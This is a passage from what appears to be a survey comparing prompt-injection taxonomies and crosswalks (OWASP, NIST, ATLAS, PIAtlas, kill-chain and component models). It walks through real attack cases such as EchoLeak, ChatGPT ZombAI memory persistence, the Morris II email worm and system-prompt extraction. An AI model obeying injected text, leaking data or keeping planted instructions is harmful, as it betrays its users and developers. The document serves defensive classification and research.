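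McHugh divides an injection differently, and one of his components, the carrier, is a good test of the six classes. A carrier is the harmless-looking material around an instruction, such as a bug report. It can fool a human reviewer or help a search system select the text. PIAtlas excludes both effects because neither acts on the model that follows the instruction. But McHugh argues that a carrier also makes the model less likely to expect an instruction. That effect does act on the model, and the attacker produces it by changing the surrounding text rather than the instruction.

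PIAtlas could classify the carrier as instruction manipulation, which already includes orders embedded in a task and indirect phrasing, so the carrier doesn't clearly require a seventh class. However, "the instruction itself" would then have to include text that isn't part of the instruction, and it is hard to prove that such a broad category is incomplete.

Social engineering and scenario framing can also be hard to distinguish. A sender who claims to be testing the assistant today is using social engineering, while one who claims that the assistant is in test mode is using scenario framing. Damianakis and Psounis accept that merging the two classes would make sense, but the merged class would no longer separate giving a reason from describing a situation. Researchers could test whether the distinction is useful by training a model to resist one kind of claim and checking whether it also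 resists the other. If it consistently did, the case for separate classes would be weaker.

The conditions for adding a class also have a gap. An attack that works through a new mechanism and appears in many incidents, but has no known defence, would fail the fourth condition and couldn't become a class. It couldn't be a technique either, because no existing class covers its mechanism. The lack of a defence is a poor reason to leave it out, because defenders would urgently need to know about it.

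Six classes therefore seem to cover the wordings documented so far. The claim that they match six separate decisions has much less support, because Damianakis and Psounis classified attack texts and didn't test whether models handle the six parts separately. An analyst can use the classes without accepting that claim, but it matters more to a researcher who expects training against one class to leave the others unaffected.

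### Lists of techniques

CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, by contrast, catalogues more than 220 named techniques in a hierarchy that covers direct and indirect routes as well as ways of writing prompts. CrowdStrike sells security products and warns readers of its page not to defend their models "blindly", so the large number also serves as marketing.

Enumeration lets a publisher add a technique as soon as someone documents it, without first deciding what it exploits in the model. It also gives testers specific things to try, whereas "social engineering" could mean almost anything. PIAtlas itself uses enumeration at its lowest level, where the sub-techniques are forms found in public sources.

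The length of a list depends on how finely its publisher divides the techniques. Base64 and hexadecimal could count as two techniques or as two examples of one technique, encoding. CrowdStrike's 220 techniques don't necessarily cover more than HackAPrompt's 29, and neither number shows how many kinds of attack are missing.

A derived scheme can reveal some of those gaps. A team could try 200 techniques from a catalogue, sort them into the PIAtlas classes, and find that it had never tested output coercion. The classes can't reveal attacks that depend on a decision missing from the scheme, so teams would have to look for those in new incidents and in injections that don't fit any class well.

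## How do researchers classify the whole course of an attack?

Some researchers classify an attack by how the text arrived, what it made the system do, and whether it lasted or spread, as well as by how it was constructed. A scheme that covers only construction, such as PIAtlas, could give two emails the same label because they use the same kind of wording, even if one makes an assistant add a silly sentence to its reply and the other makes it forward the email to everyone in the user's address book.

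### Injection methods and threats

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) introduced indirect prompt injection as a separate category. Its taxonomy classifies attacks by injection method, threat and target, which could be the general public, particular people, an automated system or the AI service itself.

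They list four methods. In passive injection, the attacker leaves text where a system will retrieve it. In active injection, the attacker sends the text to the target, and in user-driven injection, the attacker tricks a user into pasting it. The later scheme by Rossi and colleagues also uses these three names. In hidden injection, the attacker encodes the text, puts it in an image, or plants a short instruction that fetches a longer one.

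They also list six threats, and demonstrated attacks of each kind:

| Threat | One demonstration |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Bing Chat coaxed a name out of a researcher posing as a journalist, then offered a link with a code based on it |
| Fraud | Bing Chat told the user about a fake gift card prize that required logging in |
| Malware | A mock email assistant forwarded a malicious email to the user's contacts |
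| Intrusion | A mock assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize |
| Availability | Bing Chat worked on a long background task and often timed out |

Greshake and colleagues classified threats rather than techniques because they expected techniques to change as models improved. Their categories have worked fairly well. EchoLeak, which came more than two years later, still fits them as information gathering by an active method.

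The categories overlap, though. An email carrying an encoded injection is both active and hidden. Persistence, where an injection survives into later sessions, comes under intrusion, but it can make any of the other threats last longer. If an attacker plants an instruction in an assistant's memory to steal data, an analyst could reasonably classify the attack as either intrusion or information gathering.

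Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure their success rates. They reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. Their experiments used mock applications and local web pages to avoid planting injections in public.

### Delivery, modality and propagation

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) classifies attacks along three dimensions. The delivery vector is direct or indirect. The attack modality is multimodal (using images, audio or video), code injection, or a hybrid of prompt injection and an older web attack. Propagation is either recursive, where the model generates further prompts that change its own behaviour, or autonomous, where the injection spreads between agents like a worm.

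The hybrid category is the most useful addition. In one attack, a prompt made DeepSeek's chatbot decode a piece of text into web page code. The user's browser ran the code, which exposed the token that kept the user logged in. This is cross-site scripting, a much older type of attack, with the model producing the malicious code. McHugh and colleagues say web defences can miss such attacks because they check what users type but trust what the model writes.

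They call the three dimensions "orthogonal", which would mean each describes something different. But lasting effects appear under all three. Delivery includes instructions that lie dormant in a database, modality includes altered templates that affect every later session, and propagation includes recursive injections that persist. The modality categories also overlap, since an image could make a model write malicious code. And the scheme has no category for a plain text injection that doesn't spread, which is probably the most common kind.

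### Seven stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides how much the attacks have changed. They call prompts that behave like malware "promptware". They divide an attack into seven stages and apply these to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below is a tally of their case-by-case table.

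| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or the application's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model look for files, tools and other things it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive into later sessions | 17 |
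| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or achieves some other aim | 36 |

The ChatGPT ZombAI attack of October 2024 covered five of the stages. ChatGPT read a malicious web page containing text that overrode its instructions and made it save new instructions in its long-term memory. These made it keep checking a GitHub page for further commands. The attacker could therefore change what ChatGPT did after the original injection, and used this to steal data.

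Reconnaissance comes later in a prompt injection attack than in a conventional kill chain, where intruders study a target before they attack. An attacker who plants text on a web page may not know which application will read it, so the text has to instruct the application's model to identify what the application can do.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. A malicious email in a mailbox affects the model only when a search retrieves it, whereas an instruction in long-term memory can affect every conversation. They also treat persistence as a requirement for command and control. But in one of their two examples, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, persistence lasted only a single session, which doesn't fit their definition.

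They acknowledge that attackers can skip or merge stages, and offer the kill chain as an aid to thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy". This is sensible, but they also count the stages in each attack to show a trend, and that count requires clear boundaries between stages.

### Are attacks covering more stages?

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. Their figures are below, with averages calculated from them.

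| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three | Four | Five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

No attack covered more than five stages. Twenty-two covered at least four, although the paper's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one" and its introduction as "at least fifteen".

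Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and there are only three cases from 2023. The average barely changed after that.

A bigger problem is that Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and "popular" but give no rule for choosing them. By contrast, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) selected 37 papers and reports the two Google Scholar queries, the exclusions and the cut-off date of 20 October 2025 that it used. Another team could repeat that search and check what the original missed.

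Choosing prominent cases probably exaggerates the trend. Making a chatbot say something odd was news in early 2023, but by 2025 a researcher would have needed a more elaborate attack to get the same attention. Simple attacks may have remained just as common without making news.

The sample also depends heavily on a few people. Rehberger, who sorted attacks by their impact in *Trust No AI*, is the source of 12 of the 36 cases. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the kill chain paper, also co-wrote the research behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the only one with reconnaissance. The trend therefore partly reflects what these researchers decided to try.

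The figures may also understate what was possible in 2023. According to Brodt and colleagues, no case from that year involved persistence, command and control, or lateral movement. Yet Greshake and colleagues demonstrated all three that February, in separate experiments. One mock assistant reinfected itself from its saved notes, another took orders from a remote server, and an email worm spread to other users. Brodt and colleagues record the whole paper as a single three-stage attack. Their survey also includes a 2024 study whose target is listed only as a multi-agent system, so a restriction to commercial products doesn't seem to explain leaving out the mock applications.

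The survey also codes some attacks inconsistently. It counts a malicious email waiting in a mailbox as persistence, but not a poisoned web page, even though a system can also retrieve the page repeatedly. If web pages counted, two of the three 2023 attacks would rise to four stages, and several later attacks would also have higher totals.

The number of stages doesn't measure severity either. In another 2024 demonstration, a web page made Claude's computer-use agent install ordinary malware, which gave the attacker lasting remote control of the machine. Brodt and colleagues count only three stages in this attack because the malware, not the model, provided the persistence and the command channel.

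The survey shows that by 2024 researchers could make injections last and spread in working systems. This required changes in the software as well as in the attacks, since an attacker can't plant instructions in a chatbot's memory unless it has one. The trend therefore reflects what companies were building at least as much as attackers' skill.

### Seven components

People usually record a prompt injection as a block of text, whereas exploit developers can describe a buffer overflow by its parts. In August 2026, McHugh proposed a model with seven components to make records of prompt injections easier to compare. Five components describe the injected material. The other two are the delivery vector, which describes how the material gets in, and the return channel, which describes how the results get out.

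One of his examples is a malware sample that the security company Check Point documented in June 2025. It contained a message for any AI tool that might analyse it.

| Component | What it records | The malware sample |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The ordinary-looking material that contains the instruction | The program file |
| Delivery vector | Whether the text arrives directly or indirectly | Indirectly, when an analyst submits the file |
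| Concealment | How the attacker hides or disguises the text | The program assembles the text only when it runs |
| Context-break | What ends the trusted task, so that the next words read as a new instruction | An order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Privilege escalation | How the attacker gets the model to misuse its abilities or drop its restrictions | A weak attempt to bypass its restrictions |
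| Payload | What the attacker wants done | Report that the file isn't malware |
| Return channel | How results reach the attacker | None needed |

Carrier and concealment are easy to confuse. If a résumé contains white text on a white background, the résumé is the carrier and the colour is the concealment.

The message failed against every model Check Point tested, but McHugh considers it worth recording because another attacker could improve on it. A component record can describe a failed attack as fully as a successful one. McHugh also recommends recording a range of expected success rates instead of a yes or no.

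Every attack has a payload and a delivery vector, but any of the other components can be missing. A user who types a jailbreak into a chatbot doesn't need a carrier, and an attacker who only wants files deleted doesn't need a return channel.

### Why persistence has its own field

McHugh records persistence outside the seven components, with values such as "none", "memory" and "config". For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a configuration file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. The instruction arrives indirectly, perhaps in a project the user downloaded, and then persists. If "persistent" were a third type of delivery, the analyst could record only one of these two facts.

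The separate field also helps when an attacker types an instruction into an assistant that saves it to a team's shared memory, a case that is awkward to classify under OWASP's definitions. McHugh's model can record this as a direct injection with persistence in memory, even though the victim is a colleague who reads from that memory later.

### Two kinds of privilege escalation

McHugh divides privilege escalation into alignment bypass and capability abuse. In an alignment bypass, the attacker gets the model to do something its training or system prompt would otherwise make it refuse, for instance by telling it to play a character with no restrictions. In capability abuse, the attacker uses permissions the agent already has. For example, an attacker can get an assistant that is allowed to read and send email to forward a private message without jailbreaking it.

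The second kind counts as "escalation" because the attacker gains new permissions, even though the agent doesn't. An outsider who couldn't open the mailbox can now get the assistant to do it. Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy".

The kill chain has only one category here, privilege escalation, which its authors define as jailbreaking. This definition is too narrow for some of their own cases. They say EchoLeak involved privilege escalation because Copilot automatically mixed outside email with company data, but that isn't a jailbreak. McHugh classifies the same attack mainly as capability abuse.

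Better refusal training might stop an alignment bypass, but it would do little about capability abuse, where the request looks routine. To prevent that, a developer would do better to limit what the agent can access.

### Evidence for the component model

As evidence, McHugh fills in the form for EchoLeak, the malware sample, an attack on ChatGPT's memory, a method of writing jailbreaks, and a composite attack for teaching. These examples show that the form can describe quite different attacks, but he chose and labelled the examples himself.

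McHugh cites a study in which giving GPT-5 a taxonomy of jailbreaks raised its detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. That study used different categories, and he acknowledges that it doesn't validate his own.

He reports no test of whether two people would fill in the form the same way. Their answers would probably differ, because he allows several labels for the same words. An instruction to email a file to a stranger, for example, could count as both payload and capability abuse. He also asks analysts to list every objective in order, and accepts that they will disagree about where one ends and the next begins. His labelling rules may reduce these differences, but measuring the reduction would require a test.

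### Stages and components compared

A stage model puts events in order, while a component record describes one artifact, such as an email. Morris II, an email worm from March 2024, shows the difference. A malicious email entered an assistant's context, used role-play to get past the assistant's restrictions, and remained in the email database. The assistant then copied the text into outgoing messages, which infected other users' assistants. A component record could note that the email was designed to copy itself, but the record would be the same no matter how many users were affected, whereas the kill chain has a separate stage for the spread.

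The kill chain also makes it easier to find gaps in defences. Brodt and colleagues sorted existing protections by stage and found none aimed at reconnaissance.

But you can't tell much from an attack's stages about how the attacker wrote the text, and Damianakis and Psounis treat kill-chain stage and construction as separate axes. In the survey, two 2023 attacks on Bing Chat have almost identical entries, which list a poisoned web page, an instruction override and data theft. Someone testing a filter would need to know whether the two pages used similar wording, and a component record could help them find out.

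Neither kind of record converts neatly into the other. In McHugh's table matching components to stages, the payload appears under five of the seven stages and the context-break under none. Brodt and colleagues often list an instruction override as privilege escalation, whereas McHugh would usually call an order to ignore earlier instructions a context-break.

An analyst could use both by filling in a component record for each piece of injected text and noting which stages of the attack it served. For ChatGPT ZombAI, the web page would have one record and each new set of commands on GitHub would have its own, since the attacker could change the commands long after ChatGPT had read the page.

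## Where do the schemes disagree about the same attack?

Every scheme would count EchoLeak as a prompt injection. They disagree about attacks on a model with no application around it, instructions that nobody planted to do harm, and text that sits in an assistant's memory for weeks before it has any effect. Five cases bring out these differences:

- **System prompt extraction:** A customer gets a shop's chatbot to print the developer's hidden instructions.
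- **EchoLeak:** An outsider's email makes Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data.
- **Stored instruction:** An email tells an assistant to remember that its user prefers a certain hotel. A month later, in a new conversation, the assistant recommends that hotel.
- **Bare-model jailbreak:** A user persuades a model with no system prompt to write something its safety training taught it to refuse.
- **Job description:** A company hides an instruction in a job description to detect AI-written applications. An applicant who doesn't know about it uses a model to improve a résumé and sets it off.

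In the table, "stated" means the publisher's document (or, for OWASP's 2026 edition, a published account of it) puts this kind of case in that category. "Inferred" means the placement follows from the definitions, but the publisher doesn't discuss the case.

| Case | OWASP 2026 | NIST 2025 | ATLAS | PIAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt extraction | LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure (stated); LLM01, direct (inferred) | NISTAML.018 and .035, privacy (stated) | AML.T0056 or AML.T0069.002, depending on purpose (stated); AML.T0051.000 (inferred) | An injection, in whichever class fits its wording (stated) |
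| EchoLeak | LLM01, indirect, with LLM02, LLM09 and LLM10 (inferred) | NISTAML.015 and .039, privacy (inferred) | AML.T0093, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0077, among others (inferred) | An injection (stated); instruction manipulation and social engineering (inferred) |
| Stored instruction | LLM01, and ASI06 in the agentic list (stated) | NISTAML.015, integrity (inferred) | AML.T0051, with another technique under Persistence (inferred) | A familiar construction in a new channel (stated) |
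| Bare-model jailbreak | LLM01, direct (stated for jailbreaks in general, inferred for a bare model) | NISTAML.018, misuse (stated); not an injection (inferred) | AML.T0054 (stated) | Outside the taxonomy (stated) |
| Job description | LLM01 (stated in the 2025 edition, inferred for 2026) | Outside the taxonomy (inferred) | Outside the taxonomy (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) |

### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

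OWASP counts jailbreaking as a type of direct injection, which makes sense for a developer's checklist because a separate entry would repeat most of the advice. If one customer gets a shop's chatbot to write something offensive and another gets it to promise a discount, both have changed its behaviour by typing. The developer can respond to both by screening messages and limiting what the chatbot can do.

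Vassilev and colleagues define a direct injection by its structure, in which the user's text is combined with more trusted instructions, and a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get around restrictions on the model's output. One message can meet both definitions, but a jailbreak of a model that has no such instructions meets only the second.

They don't apply this consistently, since they also list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect injection, where the attacker isn't the system's user.

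MITRE lists jailbreaking as a separate technique. This suits a catalogue of attack steps, because an attacker who plants an instruction in an email needs a jailbreak only if the model would otherwise refuse the instruction. MITRE also counts changing a model's weights to remove its safeguards as a jailbreak. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and attributes it to attackers who control the model, so the two organisations disagree about whether a jailbreak requires a prompt.

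The two ATLAS techniques overlap. According to the injection entry reproduced by MITRE D3FEND, an adversary might inject a prompt directly to make the model generate harmful content, which is also the purpose of many jailbreaks. An analyst could therefore reasonably record the bare-model jailbreak as both AML.T0051.000 and AML.T0054.

Damianakis and Psounis argue that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap but that neither contains the other. They define an injection by how it works, as text that overrides the instructions of an application or user, and a jailbreak by its goal and target. Willison similarly says that an attack is an injection only if someone has joined untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt.

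Under the definition Damianakis and Psounis use, an attack on a model with no system prompt can still be an injection. Suppose a user asks a bare model to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page makes it write an advertisement instead. This is an injection because the text has overridden the user's request. The bare-model jailbreak is not, because the user is the attacker and there is no one else's instruction to override.

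They explain the boundary with a ranking of the text a model reads, summarised from several vendors' documents. The model developer's hard rules and safety training come first. The provider's system prompt, the application developer's instructions and the user's messages follow in that order. Web pages, tool outputs and automatically saved memories have no authority. A jailbreak targets the top level, while an injection makes text override a higher-ranked instruction below that level.

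To apply this ranking, an analyst has to know which rule the model broke, and outsiders often can't tell. A bank's chatbot might refuse to explain how to hide income from the tax authorities, then explain it to a user who claims to be writing a novel. The attack is an injection if the refusal came from the bank's system prompt and a jailbreak if it came from the model's training, and it could be both. The bank can check its own prompt, but a researcher labelling thousands of published conversations usually can't see the system prompts behind them.

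The distinction still matters for testing. Vassilev and colleagues list JailbreakBench, HarmBench and several other datasets for measuring how easily people can jailbreak a model, and AgentDojo for measuring how easily attackers can hijack an agent through data from tools. A company that ran only the jailbreak tests would learn little about whether an attacker could take over its assistant through an email.

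Jailbreak research is also relevant to prompt injection. Attackers developed personas and bans on refusing for jailbreaks and now use both in injections, so a team that ignored this research would have to rediscover these methods from its own incidents. Damianakis and Psounis include them in PIAtlas, but leave out datasets of harmful requests that have no trusted instructions to override.

For measurement, it is best to let one attack have both the injection and jailbreak labels. OWASP's broader category works for a checklist, but a change in the number of "injections" under that definition could come entirely from jailbreaks.

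### Does an injection need an attacker?

OWASP doesn't require an adversary to classify something as prompt injection. NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use", and MITRE defines the technique as something an adversary does.

OWASP's job description example is a poor test of this disagreement. The applicant doesn't intend to trigger anything, but the company wrote the instruction deliberately and wanted applicants' models to follow it. In NIST's terms, the company controls a resource the model reads and the user is harmed, as in many indirect injections. Whether the company counts as an attacker depends mostly on whether this is a legitimate way to catch AI-written applications. The table follows OWASP's reading, in which there is no attacker, and so places the case outside NIST and ATLAS.

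PIAtlas has the same difficulty. Damianakis and Psounis's definition requires text written by an attacker with an objective, and a response that violates the application's rules or the user's original intent. The company has an objective, and the applicant didn't intend to be exposed. The case therefore meets the definition if the company counts as an attacker, but we can't tell from the definition whether it does.

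In a simpler example, a manager emails a colleague, "Please cancel Thursday's meeting." The colleague asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the assistant cancels the meeting. The manager was writing to the colleague, not the assistant, so there is no attacker on any reading. Under OWASP's definition this is still an injection, because the email changed the assistant's behaviour in a way its developer didn't intend, but under NIST's and MITRE's definitions it is a malfunction.

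OWASP counts the cancelled meeting as prompt injection even though no attacker was involved. This is useful to the developer because an attacker could exploit the same flaw later. The developer could prevent both the accident and the attack by having the assistant ask before it changes the calendar. If OWASP required an attacker, a team might dismiss the cancelled meeting as a harmless mistake and leave the flaw in place.

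ATLAS, however, records what adversaries do. A tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's purpose, so the manager's email has no tactic because it involves no adversary. Including such cases would also make the maturity labels unreliable, since "Realized" is supposed to mean that real attackers have used a technique. MITRE can leave these cases out of ATLAS because its catalogue of software weaknesses covers the flaw itself under CWE-1427, whether or not anyone exploits it.

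NIST's labels would have a similar problem. An attack class such as NISTAML.015 can serve several objectives, but an accident has none, so an analyst would have to leave the objective blank or invent one.

A responder who finds an instruction in an old shared document can't always tell whether someone planted it to cause harm, left it there after a test, or wrote it for a human reader. Recording intent in its own field, with "unknown" as an option, would let a developer count every failure and a threat analyst count only the deliberate ones.

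### Is prompt extraction a goal, an impact or its own risk?

PIAtlas treats extracting a system prompt as a goal, and an attack's goal doesn't affect its label. A request to print the hidden instructions and a request to recommend a competitor get the same class if the attacker words them the same way. The classes are useful for finding out which wordings get through, but not for measuring how often a company's prompts leak.

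NIST, OWASP and MITRE each have at least one dedicated entry for prompt extraction. In NIST's report, Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a way to compromise privacy, and note that prompts can be commercial secrets and can matter for security. OWASP lists prompt exposure as a separate risk, and MITRE splits extraction by the attacker's purpose.

The best reason to give prompt leakage a separate category is that prompts can leak without an injection. Vassilev and colleagues describe PromptStealer, which reconstructs the prompts behind AI-generated images. It uses one model to caption the image and another to identify terms the user added to control the style. The attacker needs only the image and doesn't have to give the image generator any instructions. A chatbot could also quote its instructions in reply to an innocent question.

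Prompt extraction also has its own defence. The company running the chatbot knows the system prompt, so it can check each reply for signs of it, for example a distinctive word or a run of words copied from the prompt. This check doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the request, but a translated or paraphrased prompt would probably be harder to catch. Vassilev and colleagues caution that no one has yet shown these defences to be rigorous.

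A separate category for prompt extraction doesn't show how much harm a leak did, because a prompt that contains only an instruction to be polite gets the same identifier as one that contains a password. Recording extraction only as an impact would leave out failed attempts. To assess its exposure, a company needs to know the attacker's goal, whether the prompt leaked, and what was in it.

OWASP's and NIST's categories also overlap without fitting neatly inside each other. OWASP's Hidden Context Exposure includes retrieved policy text, which NIST would put under data extraction (NISTAML.038). But NIST's category also covers personal details that a model memorised during training, which fit better under OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure.

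### Is a stored instruction poisoning, persistence or a third type of injection?

In the hotel attack, the email first gets the assistant to save a note, which then affects a later conversation. Each scheme emphasizes one of these steps more than the other.

OWASP's agentic list calls this Memory and Context Poisoning, a name that emphasizes the memory store. LLM01 also fits, since Invicti (2026) includes memory persistence in that entry's expanded scope. But according to Respan, OWASP moves a risk to the agentic list once the model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and triggers consequences, which would put the hotel attack there.

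NIST uses "poisoning" more narrowly in its main categories. Data poisoning requires control of training data, and a saved note doesn't change what the model has learned. NIST does describe "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a retrieval system searches, but lists it as a technique for indirect injection. It mentions that agents may have memory but doesn't give attacks on memory a separate class, so under NIST's scheme the hotel attack is an indirect injection.

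Poisoning and injection overlap but are not the same. An attacker could plant a false note in an assistant's memory that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the assistant might use it the next time someone asks where to send a payment. This is poisoning, but the note contains no instruction, so calling it an injection would stretch the term to include any false information a model relies on. If OWASP classified every memory attack as injection, a team might screen memories only for commands and miss false statements.

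MITRE treats persistence as a purpose that an injection can serve. The definition that MITRE D3FEND reproduces allows an injection's effects to last for a whole session, so an analyst needs a Persistence technique mainly for effects that outlast the session. As in the Slack AI case, responders can tell from the Persistence label that ending the conversation won't end the attack, but not whether the saved text was an instruction or a false fact.

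ATLAS also has a Triggered sub-technique, which is the closest thing to a third type of injection. The label fits the hotel note, which takes effect when the user asks about travel. But it also covers an attack in which an agent acts on a malicious email as soon as it arrives, and nothing has to stay in memory for that. The label therefore doesn't indicate how long an attack lasts.

Damianakis and Psounis treat memory as one more channel through which familiar wording reaches the model. This keeps their classes stable as developers add features, but it leaves out the saving step, when an assistant may rewrite the text. For example, it might save an attacker's emailed instruction to "remember to recommend this hotel" as "the user prefers this hotel". The model would then have written the sentence that influences its answer a month later, although their definition of an injection refers to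 text that the attacker wrote. The note also no longer shows that it came from an outside email.

A third type called "stored injection" would make persistent attacks easy to find in a log, but it would replace the record of where each attack first entered. McHugh keeps that record by noting persistence in a separate field.

### The 2025 guide that maps attacks to NIST and ATLAS

Anyone who already uses one scheme would like to look up the matching category in another. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, tried to provide this for security practitioners. They work at the Japan AI Safety Institute and the government agency that hosts it. They sort attacks on AI into 11 types by technical method, and match the types and their subtypes to NIST's identifiers and ATLAS's techniques where they find a counterpart. Two types and one subtype show how the matching works:

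| Category in the guide | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.015, .018, .027, .035, .036 and .039 | AML.T0051, AML.T0054, AML.T0056 and AML.T0070 |
| Prompt stealing | NISTAML.038 | None |
| Data extraction (a subtype of gathering information about training data) | NISTAML.038 | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage |

The guide's prompt injection type matches six NIST entries, while one NIST entry, NISTAML.038, matches both the prompt stealing type and the data extraction subtype. The guide also classifies three of the disputed attacks above as prompt injection: jailbreaks, system prompt extraction, and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), which it includes even though it has a separate type for data poisoning.

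Kiribuchi and colleagues chose a simpler scheme because they find NIST's repetitive. They point out that model poisoning has three NIST identifiers, depending on the kind of system and the attacker's objective. This is a fair complaint, since readers have to look up the right one. Kiribuchi and colleagues also say that NIST's entries for indirect injection (.015) and misaligned outputs (.027) cover the same attacks and differ only in the objective, but this overstates the overlap. EchoLeak was an indirect injection meant to steal data, so it doesn't fit under misaligned outputs, which NIST files under integrity.

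The simpler scheme loses information. The guide would classify system prompt extraction, EchoLeak, the stored instruction and the bare-model jailbreak all as "prompt injection", judging by the NIST and ATLAS entries it matches to that type. A practitioner could learn the category quickly but couldn't use it to tell the four attacks apart.

The guide also can't be used to translate between NIST and ATLAS. Suppose a web page makes a chatbot coax a user into giving their name, and a company records the case as NISTAML.036. The company looks up the guide's type, prompt injection, and finds four ATLAS techniques. One of them, LLM Prompt Injection, is correct. The other three are jailbreaking the model, extracting a system prompt and poisoning a retrieval system, and the attacker may have done none of these. The guide's mappings to NIST and ATLAS can each be reasonable, but together they link six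 NIST entries to four ATLAS techniques, and most of the 24 resulting pairs don't describe the same thing.

### Why a match is rarely one to one

OWASP describes a risk in an application, MITRE describes an adversary's action, and NIST's objectives describe the property the attacker wants to violate. A single incident usually involves several of each. In the table at the start of this section, EchoLeak has four OWASP entries, two NIST identifiers and at least three ATLAS techniques, and no OWASP entry corresponds to exactly one technique and one identifier.

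The word "match" can also refer to quite different relations:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| One includes the other | OWASP's LLM01 includes ATLAS's Indirect sub-technique |
| The two overlap | NIST's direct prompting attacks and ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak both include jailbreaks by prompt, but only NIST's class includes prompt extraction and only ATLAS's includes changing the weights |
| One can lead to the other | An indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) can lead to a leak from connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
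| One makes the other possible | The weakness CWE-1427 makes the technique AML.T0051 possible |
| One helps prevent the other | A limit on an agent's permissions reduces the damage from LLM01 |

A crosswalk that puts two identifiers side by side doesn't show whether one category includes the other or just sometimes leads to it. If LLM01 includes Indirect, a company can move every Indirect case in its records to LLM01. But if an injection can lead to a leak without always causing one, the company has to check each case to see whether anything leaked.

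An Indirect label can safely be converted to LLM01, but not the other way around, because LLM01 also includes direct injections, jailbreaks and accidents. All five cases in this section can fall under LLM01. A correct conversion to ATLAS would put the bare-model jailbreak under AML.T0054 and EchoLeak under a series of techniques. ATLAS has no category for the accidentally cancelled meeting.

OWASP's 2026 appendix maps whole entries, so it can't show these distinctions within LLM01. It includes both ATLAS techniques and CWE weaknesses, which would relate to the same OWASP risk in different ways.

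OWASP's separate *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, is much larger. It connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and standards from ISO, the international standards body. Its stated purpose is to help organisations find the controls that address a risk and see where they have gaps.

Matching risks by the controls (safeguards) they share is useful for compliance, but one control can address risks that have little in common. Limiting an agent's permissions, for example, reduces the harm from a hijacked agent and also from one that deletes files by mistake. A compliance officer could use that match as it stands, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the two failures are the same kind of attack.

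Crosswalks also go out of date without any visible error. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched prompt injection to AML.T0051 as a whole, before MITRE added the Triggered sub-technique beneath it. The match still works, but it now covers a category they never considered.

To convert its old records reliably, a company therefore needs the injected text, if it still has it, along with records of where the text came from and what the system did. An analyst can then reclassify each case under the new definitions. From the label "LLM01" alone, the analyst can't tell whether an outsider stole the company's data, a customer got a chatbot to write a rude poem, or an AI assistant misunderstood an email.

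## Do the categories hold up when real attacks are labelled?

Taxonomy designers usually illustrate their categories with a few attacks they picked themselves. Damianakis and Psounis also tested theirs at scale by having a language model apply the six wording classes of PIAtlas to 8,663 attack texts. The model applied the classes much as their designer did, and the results suggest that popular benchmarks leave out wordings that attackers use. But the labels only describe how attacks were worded and don't measure whether they succeeded, and one of the main comparisons depends heavily on a single dataset.

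### PICorpus

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets, released between January 2022 and May 2026, into PICorpus. They included only datasets licensed for redistribution. This excludes most of the security company Lakera's records, which are private and include more than 40 million raw submissions to Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password.

The twenty datasets contained 868,374 records, almost half of them exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates left 444,498 distinct instructions. Half of these came from Lakera's games and a third from LLMail-Inject, a competition to hijack a simulated email assistant. The total overstates the number of attacks because some players of the games submitted text that wasn't an attack.

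Only a small part of the collection has labels. Damianakis and Psounis replaced the attacker's request with a placeholder where they could, leaving a template that shows how the attack is worded. They then used Claude Opus 5.5 to label all 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject. The model read each template separately, listed every technique it found and quoted the words that showed it. More than 99.5% of the quotations matched the text exactly, so the model rarely invented evidence, but its labels could still be wrong.

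### Agreement between the model and its designer

The first author labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels or the source of each text. He and Psounis compared the two sets of labels using micro-F1. If *a* is the number of labels that both assigned, *m* the number that only the model assigned and *h* the number that only the human assigned, the score is

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *m* + *h*)

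A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. "Micro" means the score pools the counts from all classes, so common classes affect it more than rare ones.

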